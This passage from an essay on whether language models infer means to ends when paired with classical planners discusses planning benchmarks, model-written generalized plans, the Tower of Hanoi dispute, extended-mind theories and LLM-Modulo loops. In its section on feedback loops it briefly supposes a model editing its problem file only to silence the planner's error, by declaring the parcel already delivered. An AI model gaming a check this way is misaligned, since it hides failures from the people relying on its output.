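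A written plan may therefore have no influence on the file. A direct test would change the plan in the trace, let the model continue from there, and check whether the file changes. The labels in the solver-like behavior study come instead from comparing finished texts.

The model may also have worked out a plan without writing it in the trace. A language model does a lot of computation for every token it produces, and it could have selected going to the shop before writing anything about the van. Similarly, Anscombe's man at the pump can act on his reasons without having recited them to himself.

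This possibility is more plausible for small problems, because short plans may not need much writing. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld problems with at most 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and plan together. None of the problems needed more than ten steps. A capable model could conceivably work out a four-step delivery without writing anything about it.

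Long plans seem to take more written reasoning to find. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 problems and GPT-5 solved 205, an improvement they attribute to GPT-5's training for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more when the problems became harder to read, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. If models need that much text to find a long plan, a model whose trace has hardly any solver-like text probably hasn't found one. The lack of such text is therefore better evidence that the model didn't work out a plan when the problem has a hundred parcels than when it has one.

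### Able to plan, but planning?

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote good input files for cocktail problems that it couldn't solve itself, so the solver must have found the plans. This argument didn't require a trace of the model's reasoning, and it is sound as long as the model can't solve the problems. It also fitted the wider claim, defended most prominently by Subbarao Kambhampati, that language models cannot plan on their own.

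The premise is no longer true of the best models. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, each model had one attempt to find a plan itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than the best planner. Some of the strongest models' valid plans were several hundred steps long.

Some of this could have been recall, so the researchers also replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360 problems, 14 fewer than before. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, which may have helped it. In the four domains it never recognized, it solved seven fewer problems than before. On Transport, the domain most like the delivery problem, it solved 30 of 45 problems with ordinary names and 34 with random ones, while the best planners solved 33.

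Other tests from 2026 make language models look much weaker. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved by writing the plan itself:

| Test | Model | Problems | Ordinary names | Altered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld | 68 | 64 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | GPT-5 | Same | 57 | 42 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Same | 44 | 26 |
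| Debnath and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-72B | Blocksworld, up to eight blocks | 67.5 | 40 |
| Obadinma and Zhu | DeepSeek-R1 | An easier Blocksworld benchmark | 89 | 56 (random words), 33 (misleading words) |
| Obadinma and Zhu | o4-mini | Same | 92 | 44 (random words), 40 (misleading words) |

The last two rows come from Obadinma and Zhu's *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026). They trained a small model to invent names that would make planners fail, which is a harsher test than random strings. Their figures are for models that wrote a plan in one attempt, without feedback.

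Percentages from different tests aren't comparable. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 89% of the easy Blocksworld problems but 42% of the hard ones (19 of 45). The low scores in the table also come mostly from older models. Qwen 2.5-72B, which solved almost none of Debnath and colleagues' Logistics problems, predates today's reasoning models and had little room to reason. A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored only 54% to 66% in *DisasterBench* (2026), depending on the prompting method. But models in that benchmark had to produce sequences of software tools, and only exact matches counted, so a different sequence that also worked would presumably have been marked as a failure.

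The old argument that the planner must have worked out the plan because the model couldn't therefore still applies in some cases. If Qwen 2.5-72B writes a good Logistics file and a planner solves it, the planner almost certainly derived the plan. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model, the planner, or both could have worked it out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to work out the plan doesn't show that it did so while translating, because having an ability is different from using it on a given occasion. Aristotle similarly distinguished having knowledge from using it. A courier who knows every street in town can still follow her navigation device without thinking about the route, especially if she trusts the device and has other things on her mind. We can infer from her knowledge that she could have planned today's route, but we would need to know something about today's trip to find out whether she did.

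A model's ability to do something when asked is a poor guide to whether it does so during another task. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names in a simple navigation task really meant, and it recovered most of the meanings. It planned well when they put its own translations back into the problem. But it often failed when it had to plan with the misleading names, although nothing prevented it from translating them first.

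Corrêa and colleagues asked models only for a plan, while a model in the delivery system has to write a specification in two files and can leave the planning to the planner. For open models, researchers can read the reasoning traces to see how often the model plans anyway. GPT-OSS almost never planned when it wrote PDDL. DeepSeek often started to, but the planner usually returned a different plan. There is no comparable evidence for the closed models, which include the strongest planners. Corrêa and colleagues used Gemini's reasoning tokens, but according to Amonkar and colleagues, Google's interface returns at most a summary, and the absence of a plan from a summary doesn't show that the model didn't make one.

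## What changes when the model writes a program that produces the plans?

If a model plans while it writes PDDL, the planner usually repeats that work. If the model instead writes a program that produces plans without searching, no later component does the planning, so the program must already contain the choice of means.

A program like this is a generalized plan. It takes any problem from a domain and returns a plan for it. Researchers have worked on generalized plans since the early 1970s, when Fikes, Nilsson and Peter Hart had the robot Shakey store its plans in a general form for later use. Language models offered a new way to produce generalized plans, because they can read a domain file and write Python.

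### One routine for every delivery

For deliveries, the program can be very short:

```
def get_plan(van_at, parcel_at, goal):
    plan = []
    for p in parcel_at:
        if parcel_at[p] == goal[p]:
            continue
        if van_at != parcel_at[p]:
            plan.append(("drive", van_at, parcel_at[p]))
        plan.append(("load", p, parcel_at[p]))
        plan.append(("drive", parcel_at[p], goal[p]))
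        plan.append(("unload", p, goal[p]))
        van_at = goal[p]
    return plan
```

For the single parcel at the shop, this returns the same four steps as before. Each further parcel adds at most four more, so *n* parcels take at most 4*n* steps. The plans can be longer than necessary. If ten parcels have to go from the shop to the home, the van carries them one at a time and the plan has 40 steps, whereas carrying all ten together would take 22. But the program runs in almost no time, even for 200 parcels, when there are 3 × 4<sup>200</sup> possible states.

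The routine works because loading requires the van to be where the parcel is, a road joins every pair of places, and delivering one parcel never undoes the delivery of another. Someone who knows these facts can work out that taking the parcels one at a time will always succeed. The interpreter compares places and adds steps to a list, without using these facts or trying a step to see whether it leads towards the goal.

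The running program changes its plan when the end changes, for example if the customer wants the parcel at the depot, but it doesn't respond to changes in what actions require. The function that Silver and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write receives only the objects, the initial state and the goal, not the domain file. If the company's vans started collecting parcels by drone, a planner with an updated domain file would leave out the trip to the shop, while the program would keep sending the van there until someone rewrote it. So the step from means-end premises to a choice of means took place when the model settled on the strategy.

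### Strategies from GPT-4

Silver and colleagues had GPT-4 work in stages. It summarized the domain in words, described a strategy for solving every problem in it, and then wrote the strategy in Python. They told it to avoid search, and when they left that instruction out, it often proposed a search. They ran each program on training problems and reported any failure to GPT-4, up to four times. The failure could be a Python error, a timeout, a badly written plan or a plan that a validator rejected. They ran the whole process ten times for each of seven domains, with 30 test problems each time.

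The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by the full method and by versions that lacked one part of it:

| Domain | Full method | No summary or strategy in words | No debugging | No meaningful names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery (newspapers) | 90 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Forest (hiking to a goal) | 100 | 100 | 62 | 11 |
| Gripper (carrying balls) | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Miconic (running elevators) | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
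| Ferry (moving cars between islands) | 80 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy (stacking by weight) | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

When a program written by GPT-4, a model now long out of date, solved all its training problems, it nearly always solved the much larger test problems too. In Heavy, for example, the training problems had at most 10 objects and the test problems had at least 100. The successful programs therefore contained general strategies rather than answers fitted to the examples.

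The strategy GPT-4 described in words also affected the program it wrote. In Miconic, it nearly always described an elevator sweeping up through the floors and down again, and then had trouble ordering the floors in Python. When the researchers removed the step of describing a strategy, GPT-4 often wrote a program that carried one passenger at a time, which is easier to code. This change is better evidence that the text influenced the program than a plan merely appearing in a reasoning trace.

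Many failures came from the strategy. In Spanner, a worker walks down a corridor, collecting spanners and tightening nuts, and can't turn back. The sample problems listed the links between places in one direction only, but GPT-4 consistently assumed that they worked both ways. The interpreter executed this bad strategy exactly as written. A planner would have used only the links listed in the file. GPT-4 seems to have reasoned from what corridors are usually like instead of from the premises it was given.

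### Better programs

In Silver and colleagues' method, the model turns its strategy into code even if the strategy is wrong. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had the model correct its strategy before writing the code. The strategy is in pseudocode, which a computer can't run, so the model follows it to write a plan for a small problem, and a validator checks the plan. If the plan fails, the model has to identify which part of the strategy caused the failure and explain why.

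In a domain with trucks and airplanes, one early strategy called for loading a package onto an airplane while the package was still in the truck. The model traced the failure to the rule that the package must be at the airplane's location, and added a step to unload the truck. This correction looks like means-end reasoning, and the model made it before it had written a program.

With this method, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved an average of 82% of the problems across 17 domains, compared with 56% for Silver and colleagues' original method. Stein and colleagues read the perfect-scoring programs from two of their models and concluded that these would solve every problem the benchmarks' generators could produce, however large. A planner using FF's heuristic solved more, 95% within the same 45 seconds, but the programs were usually much faster on problems both could solve.

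Programs can also produce short plans. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write programs, then combine and vary the better ones over ten generations, keeping those that produced the shortest plans. They scored each plan by dividing the length of the shortest known plan by the plan's own length. The delivery routine would score 22/40, or 0.55, on the ten parcels. GenePlan averaged 0.91 over eight domains, close to the 0.93 that Fast Downward averaged with 30 minutes per problem. GenePlan's programs took about half a second per problem.

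In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write policies, which are functions that choose one action for the current state instead of returning a whole plan. If a policy chooses an impossible action, other code substitutes a random possible one. The system returns a plan only if the plan reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid. The policies solved 563 of 900 problems, and the planner LAMA solved 557. The policies solved every problem in six domains but none in two others.

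This guarantee of validity gives little evidence about whether the model chose the steps as means. For several transport problems, the policies' plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's, and Chen and colleagues found that policies sometimes randomly picked unnecessary actions that undid earlier ones. A van that took random legal actions would also eventually deliver the parcel, and its plan would be valid even though nobody had inferred it.

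### Derived or recalled?

A model might write a working program from memory, in which case someone else did the inference. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) describes a likely example. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle although the prompt didn't name it. Its output included a link to the Wikipedia article, which contains a solution to a slightly different version. Codex had adapted the code, but when the researchers removed the word "disks" from the variable names, it apparently could no longer solve the puzzle.

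Removing meaningful names from a whole domain is a broader test of the same kind:

| Study | Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved without meaningful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | GPT-4 | 62% | 4% |
| Stein and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76% | 35% |
| Murray and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues (policies) | DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models | 63% | Better in one domain, worse in two, similar in seven |

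The first three rows are weaker evidence that the models depended on recall than they seem, because a model can use names both to recognize a familiar problem and to understand what kind of thing an action is. A courier would find it harder to plan if her instructions read "action2 requires predicate1", even on her first delivery, when she had no earlier ones to recall.

Stein and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving domains new but meaningful names. Ferry became a story about a squirrel that moves nuts by jumping between trees. With these names, GPT-4o's average stayed at 76%. Gripper fell from 100% to 67% and Spanner from 33% to 0%, while the hiking domain rose from 33% to 100%. Each domain had only three runs, so each of the two falls could reflect one fewer successful run. GPT-4o therefore didn't need the familiar words, but it did need meaningful ones. It could still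 have recognized Ferry's structure in the squirrel story, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized standard domains with random names in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests.

The complete failure in Murray and colleagues' test is also hard to interpret, because Stein and colleagues got some working programs from the same model, GPT-4o. In Stein and colleagues' newspaper-delivery domain, which is much like one of Murray and colleagues', the programs solved every problem even without meaningful names. The result evidently depends on the prompts and the method as well as the model.

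Newly invented domains provide better evidence of derivation. Silver and colleagues invented Heavy, in which items go into a box and each must rest on a heavier one, so a program has to find the heaviest item by comparing pairs. Murray and colleagues invented two more domains, about trading and academic research, and GenePlan's programs solved all the test problems in both. The models can't have memorized programs for these domains, though they had surely seen code that sorts things by weight.

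### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that Codex had solved, became the subject of a dispute about whether reasoning models can plan. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual method works backwards from the goal. The largest disk can't move to the third peg until the others are on the middle peg, so getting them there becomes a subgoal, which the player achieves by the same method with one disk fewer. For *n* disks, this takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

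In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and eventually fell to near zero. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) asked models for a program instead. Several wrote a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figure, and acknowledges running too few trials for a strong statistical result.

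The reply also blamed limits on output length, but this explanation is less convincing. By Lawsen's revised estimate, the models had room for 12 or 13 disks, so he suggests they decided to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that length was not the main problem, in a test where no output reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models worked through the puzzle in stages but still failed when it was large enough.

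Asking for a program, however, separates choosing a method from carrying it out. Once a player has a method for the Tower of Hanoi, none of the moves requires a decision. *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) describes algorithms that a player can apply "with eyes closed". A model that has the method but goes wrong at move 40 has made a mistake in execution, which an interpreter would handle if the model wrote a program. Shojaee and colleagues' own experiment supports this reading, because if supplying the algorithm makes no difference, the models probably weren't failing for lack of one.

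But a model's having the method doesn't show that the model inferred it. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so letting models write code would reveal nothing about whether they can reason. That is a fair objection to testing models on the Tower of Hanoi, though it doesn't apply to a newly invented domain.

### Inference or selection?

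Even in a new domain, a program may succeed because of testing. If a validator rejects bad programs until a good one appears, the model may contribute only variation. Natural selection produces good wings in a similar way, without anyone inferring that wings would be useful.

Testing can help by giving the model information or by providing a way to choose among finished programs. Suppose the validator reports that a plan loads a parcel while the van is somewhere else. A model that uses this report to correct its strategy resembles a courier who finds a gate locked and thinks again. Broome counts readiness to change one's mind after a check as part of reasoning. But keeping the best of several programs requires no reasoning about deliveries.

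Stein and colleagues measured several of these contributions by removing one part of their method at a time. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across the 17 domains:

| Model | Full method | Only one initial program | No debugging of the strategy | No explanation of errors before fixing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 40 | 49 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 | 48 | 45 | 50 | 42 |
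| Qwen3 Thinking | 64 | 65 | 59 | 54 |

GPT-4o benefited most when it started again with a new program and the researchers kept the best one. Qwen3, a reasoning model, gained nothing from this but did ten points worse when it no longer had to explain its errors. The small differences may be due to chance, but the larger ones suggest that selection matters less for models that can make good use of an explanation.

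Murray and colleagues tested selection more directly by giving every program the same score, so that GenePlan could no longer select the better ones. GenePlan's average score over the eight domains fell from 0.91 to about 0.56, but the programs still solved every test problem in all the domains except the elevator domain. GPT-4o could therefore find a working method in the other seven without selection, though selection made the plans much shorter.

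Selection also can't easily explain why the programs generalize. Stein and colleagues debugged and chose programs using six small problems per domain. A program that breaks down at fifty cars could solve these problems just as well as one that handles any number. The best programs worked at any size, so the model must have written them in a general form before they were selected.

### When the program searches

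Some domains have no simple routine to write down. One is Sokoban, where a single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Murray and colleagues found that GenePlan tried to build a search algorithm for it. The program solved none of the problems, while Fast Downward solved most.

Had the program worked, the model would have written a solver, and the program's search would have produced each plan. Similarly, Malte Helmert didn't work out any delivery routes when he wrote Fast Downward. Where the derivation takes place depends on whether the program already contains the choice of means or has to search for one, so knowing that a model wrote the program doesn't settle the question. Many useful programs would do some of each. For example, a delivery program for a town with missing roads could have a fixed rule to collect a parcel before taking it to its destination, and search only for the route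 between the two places.

The model can also write just the heuristic that guides a planner's search. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 25 heuristics for each of eight domains and kept the one that did best on each domain's training problems. They sent no errors back to the model. A simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with these heuristics, compared with 243 with FF's heuristic and 120 with breadth-first search.

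The selected Blocksworld heuristic adds one for each misplaced block and two for every block on top of it. This contains means-end information, since the blocks on top have to move before the one underneath can, but it isn't a plan. Its score resembles the differences that the General Problem Solver tried to reduce. The search still checks every step, so a poor heuristic can slow the planner down but can't make it return an invalid plan. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) divides the work the same way for problems that are hard to express in PDDL.

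Such a heuristic can contain more or less of the derivation. If it always gave the exact distance to the goal, the planner could reach the goal without searching, by moving to the neighbouring state with the lowest number each time. A heuristic that gave every state the same number would provide no guidance, leaving the whole derivation to the search. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics lie somewhere in between. With them, the planner solved at least 253 problems that breadth-first search couldn't solve within the limits, but it still had to search for the plans. Model-written heuristics aren't always so useful. Chen and colleagues' planner solved 397 of 900 problems with them, fewer than the 430 solved with FF's heuristic.

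### A means to no particular end

Suppose a model did work out the delivery routine before anybody had mentioned this parcel or this customer. One could object that the model inferred how to deliver parcels in general, but not that the van should go to the shop. When the customer's request arrives, the program handles it only by following the routine. On this view, nothing in the system infers a means to the customer's end.

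People often act on general plans too. Bratman treats policies, such as always wearing a seat belt, as general intentions. A courier may have decided years ago to take urgent parcels one at a time because she worked out that this was the most reliable method. She doesn't work it out again every morning, but she still drives to the shop today as a means of delivering today's parcel. Similarly, Boghossian's tennis player has one general intention about backhands and forehands that guides every stroke.

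These cases show that reasoning about a type of problem can supply the means to a particular end, as long as something applies the general conclusion to the case. The courier has to notice that today's parcel is at the shop. The running program does something similar when it looks up the parcel's location and puts the shop into the "drive" step. So the derivation of the four-step plan is split between the model, which works out that the van should go wherever the parcel is, and the program, which determines that today this means the shop.

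The comparison is also weaker because the courier knows why she has her rule. If a colleague has already brought the parcel to the depot by drone, she skips the trip to the shop, even if she has never considered that possibility before. The program has only the rule, so it is more like a new employee who follows a manual without knowing the reasons behind it and can't tell when the instructions no longer make sense. The manual's author did the reasoning about deliveries but didn't make any.

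On the functional account, the model can still count as making a means-end inference. That account requires a represented end and a selection that depends on it, and "this parcel must get from one place to another" can be a represented end even if the places are variables. Accounts that require an intention are harder to satisfy, because the model wrote a routine for whoever might use it, whereas the courier adopted her policy to do her own job. Once written, the program can keep producing plans without anyone running the model again.

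## Can the inference belong to the whole system?

A clerk and a puzzle enthusiast could split the work of planning a delivery. The clerk takes the customer's request, replaces every word with a meaningless token and sends the result to the enthusiast as a puzzle. She solves it and sends back four moves. The clerk turns the tokens back into words and reads, "Drive to the shop, load the parcel, drive to the home, unload the parcel."

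The enthusiast had never heard of the parcel, so she didn't choose the trip to the shop as a way of getting it home. The clerk knew what the customer wanted, but he learned the route from the enthusiast's moves rather than working it out himself. Yet together they got from the customer's end to a means of achieving it.

In the basic pipeline, the model is like the clerk and the planner is like the enthusiast. On the composite view, the model supplies premises about parcels and vans, the planner derives a plan from them, and only the whole system infers the means from the end. This view is less promising for a program that already contains a delivery routine, because the model does most of the deriving before the program runs.

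### Notebooks and rotation buttons

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that thinking can take place partly outside the thinker. Clark and Chalmers imagine a person judging whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. She can rotate a shape in her mind, or she can press a button that rotates it on the screen. In a third, future case, a neural implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think we would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and they conclude that we should count the computer's work too, because it is the same work done in a different place. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that something done outside the head is part of a cognitive process if we would readily call it part of one when done inside the head.

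Real Tetris players have the first two options. Clark and Chalmers cite research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds mentally. Players often rotated a shape to find out whether it would fit, as well as to move it into position, so pressing the button was sometimes a way of working on the problem.

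Calling a planner is similar. Sending the file doesn't move the parcel, but it helps the pipeline find out what to do. If a courier's brain contained a module that took in facts about roads and returned routes, we would count the module's work as part of her reasoning, even if she couldn't observe it. By the parity principle, the planner's search should count as part of the pipeline's reasoning too.

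How convincing this is depends on how closely we compare the two, which the parity principle doesn't specify. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that parity arguments either let in too much or fail to settle how much detail the comparison should include. A planner and a courier both find routes, but if we look at the details, a planner that generates thousands of states for ten parcels may resemble nothing in the courier's head.

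Clark and Chalmers also apply their view to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They find the case convincing because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily retrieve the information, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted it at some point in the past. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

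A planner in a fixed pipeline has the first two features, because a script calls it for every request. If the planner is only one of several tools, the model might not call it. Automatic trust depends on what the model does with the plan it gets back. Past acceptance doesn't apply, because the plan is new. The domain file is more like the notebook in that respect, because it stores facts about vans and parcels that an expert once accepted.

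But Otto wants to see the exhibition, and he has a mind with or without the notebook. The composite view makes the stronger claim that a model and a planner can make an inference together when neither makes one alone.

### Cockpits and Chinese rooms

Research on distributed cognition fits this claim better, because it doesn't start from a single thinker. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies an airliner's cockpit as one cognitive system. As the plane slows to land, the pilots have to change the shape of its wings at particular speeds. They look up these speeds beforehand and set small markers at them on the airspeed dial, so during the approach they only have to compare the needle with the markers. The cockpit keeps track of the speeds, although neither pilot has to remember them.

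*Distributed Cognition*, by Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, counts things as part of a cognitive process based on how they work together, regardless of where they are. The pipeline easily qualifies, because information about the parcel passes from the request to the file to the plan, changing form each time. But a system can process information this way without making an inference. For example, markers on a dial can help store speeds in a cockpit even if nothing in the cockpit takes one fact to support another.

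Some of Searle's critics made a bolder claim for whole systems, known as the systems reply. They said that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but the system made up of the man, the rule book and his notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say this proves little, because the man's brain could run a second system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

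Suppose the puzzle enthusiast memorizes the clerk's list of words and tokens. If she learns only which marks go together, she still won't know what a parcel is, but if she learns what the words mean, she can make the whole inference herself. So putting all the parts in one head isn't enough for her to understand the problem, which is Searle's point.

The composite view does not require understanding, however. The whole pipeline includes the connections between the planner's symbols and a real parcel, so it has premises about that parcel in at least a functional sense. This is the composite view's main advantage over attributing the inference to the planner alone.

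### Connected to a process or part of it?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with her. They mock the idea of the extended mind by asking why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. Close interaction is not enough to make one process part of another. Nerve cells release chemicals that make a muscle contract, for example, but releasing the chemicals is not part of the muscle's contraction.

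Adams and Aizawa say that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognitive processes must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of stop signs and written words, doesn't come from social convention. On their view, thoughts are representations of this kind.

A PDDL file would fail this condition, because `van-at` means what its human users decided it should mean. It is an open question whether anything inside a language model has meaning that doesn't depend on people in this way. If nothing does, the condition rules out the planner, the model and the composite system alike, so it wouldn't help us choose between them.

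Clark replies in the same volume that the pencil question is badly put. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system can help the monkey see a spiral without itself thinking that a spiral is there. Even if a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, not every part of the agent must. Clark asks instead when an object becomes part of a larger cognitive system, and argues that this depends on reliable access and trust.

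In *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) goes further and denies that the inference from coupling is a fallacy. She thinks that, once we have some minimal idea of what cognition is, coupling is the best guide to where a cognitive system ends. She points out that nerves and muscles are both parts of a neuromuscular system, though neither is part of the other.

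But a part can belong to a system without taking part in everything the system does. *Haugeland's Argument* (2012), a blog post by a co-author of Adams and Aizawa's book *The Bounds of Cognition*, accepts that cognitive systems can extend beyond the body but denies that cognitive processes do. It compares cognitive systems to computing systems, in which not every part computes. A computer's power supply, for example, belongs to the system but doesn't compute.

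We say that a person digests lunch, although the digestion takes place in the gut. We could likewise say that the system plans, even if all of the planning takes place in the solver. The composite view is more than a way of speaking only if the inference itself involves both components. There is a good case that it does in the basic pipeline, because the planner's derivation is connected to this parcel only through the model's contribution, and no means is selected until the planner carries out that derivation.

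A further worry is that if the planner belongs to the system, so might the map that the roads came from, or even the whole internet. Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases will be unclear, but they expect the internet to fail their conditions for most people. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, suggests dropping the question of what is part of a mind and asking which components matter for a particular operation at a particular time. For one delivery, those components might include the web page that gave the customer's address, but not the rest of the web or even every part of the computer.

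### Which parts belong?

Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external component would make the system less capable, just as removing part of the brain would. This suggests a test for whether a planner is part of the system. In 2023 the planner easily passed, since GPT-4 solved every cocktail problem with a suitable planner and none by itself. But Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve about as many planning problems as the best planners, so removing the planner from a system that uses Gemini might make little difference. By this test, the planner would then be part of the older system but not the newer one, even if it carried out the same search in both.

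Removing a component shows whether the system could work without it, not what the component did on a given occasion. The test is also too generous. Even the power supply would pass it, because the system can do nothing without power.

Substitution is more informative. If we replace the planner with another that reads the same file, the four-step plan will usually come out again, so having a planner matters, but it need not be this one. If we replace it with a table that contains the answer to this one problem, the same plan comes out even though nothing derives it, so the output can stay the same when the inference is gone.

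We could also replace the planner with a courier who reads PDDL. She would recognize that the file describes a delivery and work out the route. We would then say that she made the whole inference and that the model was her translator. The composite view is attractive for the actual pipeline because the planner, unlike the courier, has no knowledge of deliveries.

Philosophers of science have a stricter test, called mutual manipulability. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, which takes the test from a 2012 paper by David Kaplan, counts a component as part of a mechanism if changing the component changes what the mechanism does, and if changing what the mechanism does changes the component's state or behavior. It proposes applying the test to people who work with AI, by altering a model's memory to see whether the person's reasoning changes, and altering the person's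 goals to see whether the model's internal processes change.

For the delivery system, the test gives these results:

| Component | Does changing it change the plan? | Does a new delivery goal change its state or behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, if it writes a different goal or leaves out a road | Yes, it writes a different file |
| Planner | Yes, a poor heuristic can lead to a five-step plan | Yes, it searches for a different result |
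| Domain file written by an expert | Yes, a missing precondition can lead to a useless plan | No, the file is the same for every delivery |
| Power supply | Yes, without it there is no plan | Hardly |

The test rightly excludes the power supply, and it includes the model and the planner. But it also seems to exclude the domain file, which contains the central means-end premises. A premise can contribute to an inference without changing, though. The courier's belief that she can load a parcel only at the van's location also stays the same whatever she is delivering. The test is better suited to a mechanism's working parts than to the information the mechanism stores.

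The test may also include too much in the system. A different request from the user leads to a different plan, and a different plan changes what the user does next, so the user passes the test too. We would need some other reason to leave her out of the composite system. So the test gives good evidence that the model and the planner work as one mechanism, but it can't settle whether that mechanism performs an inference.

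### When failures return to the model

Clark and Chalmers describe a coupled system as one with two-way interaction. In the simplest pipeline, almost all the influence runs from the model to the planner. Many newer systems fit the description better because the model revises the file in response to the planner's failures.

Suppose the model leaves the van's starting location out of the file. The planner treats missing facts as false, so the van isn't anywhere and can't drive, and the planner reports that there is no plan. The model can use that report to correct the file, but it has to work out what a delivery needs and identify the missing location. The planner then uses the correction as a premise. If the planner eventually finds a plan, it will have derived it from a file that the model wrote partly by thinking about what a solution needs.

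Such a loop can miss errors in the model's file. If the model leaves out the rule that the van must be at the shop to load the parcel, the planner finds a three-step plan and reports no error, so nothing prompts the model to revise the file. Running the plan in a simulator or on a robot could reveal the mistake. The model could also edit the file in a way that only removes the error message. For example, it could write that the parcel is already at the home, and the planner would then return an empty plan.

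Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a different loop, LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests the plans. They deny that language models can plan by themselves, and think that people who claim otherwise often confuse knowing about planning with assembling a plan that works. For example, a model can give sensible general advice about a wedding without making sure that the steps don't interfere with each other. But they also object to using models as "glorified translators", citing Liu and colleagues' pipeline as one example, because they think this wastes models' rough knowledge of almost everything.

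In LLM-Modulo, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Outside programs, called critics, test it. Some check whether it is correct, and others may judge its style.
3. If a critic objects, a controller turns the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be as little as "try again" or as much as a list of every error, and some critics suggest repairs.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until the critics that check correctness accept one or the system reaches its limit.

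The model can also help experts write the domain description that the critics use. Any plan the system returns is correct according to that description, but finding one depends on what the model suggests. In tests from 2023, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems. When misleading names disguised the blocks, it solved only about 10%, because the models seldom proposed anything close to a solution.

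LLM-Modulo is the best case for the composite view if Kambhampati and colleagues are right about what the model does. The model, on their account, generates a candidate plan without deriving it, and a critic that only accepts or rejects plans never selects a step. Still, the final plan depends on the goal and the action descriptions, because the critics would reject it if either changed in a relevant way. The derivation would therefore belong only to the whole loop, whereas in the basic pipeline the planner does it alone.

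That description needs at least two qualifications. A model that reads "the van is not at the shop" and adds a trip there is using a premise to choose a step, not just guessing. The strongest models can also now often write a correct plan at the first attempt. If the critics accept that plan straight away, the model may have done all of the deriving and the critics only checked the result. So how the same components divide the inference can depend on how good the model's proposals are.

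Kambhampati and colleagues keep users out of the inner loop, partly because repeated prompting can produce a "Clever Hans effect". Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioners. Likewise, a user who keeps asking for another plan until she sees one that works may be selecting the means herself.

### Who gets the credit?

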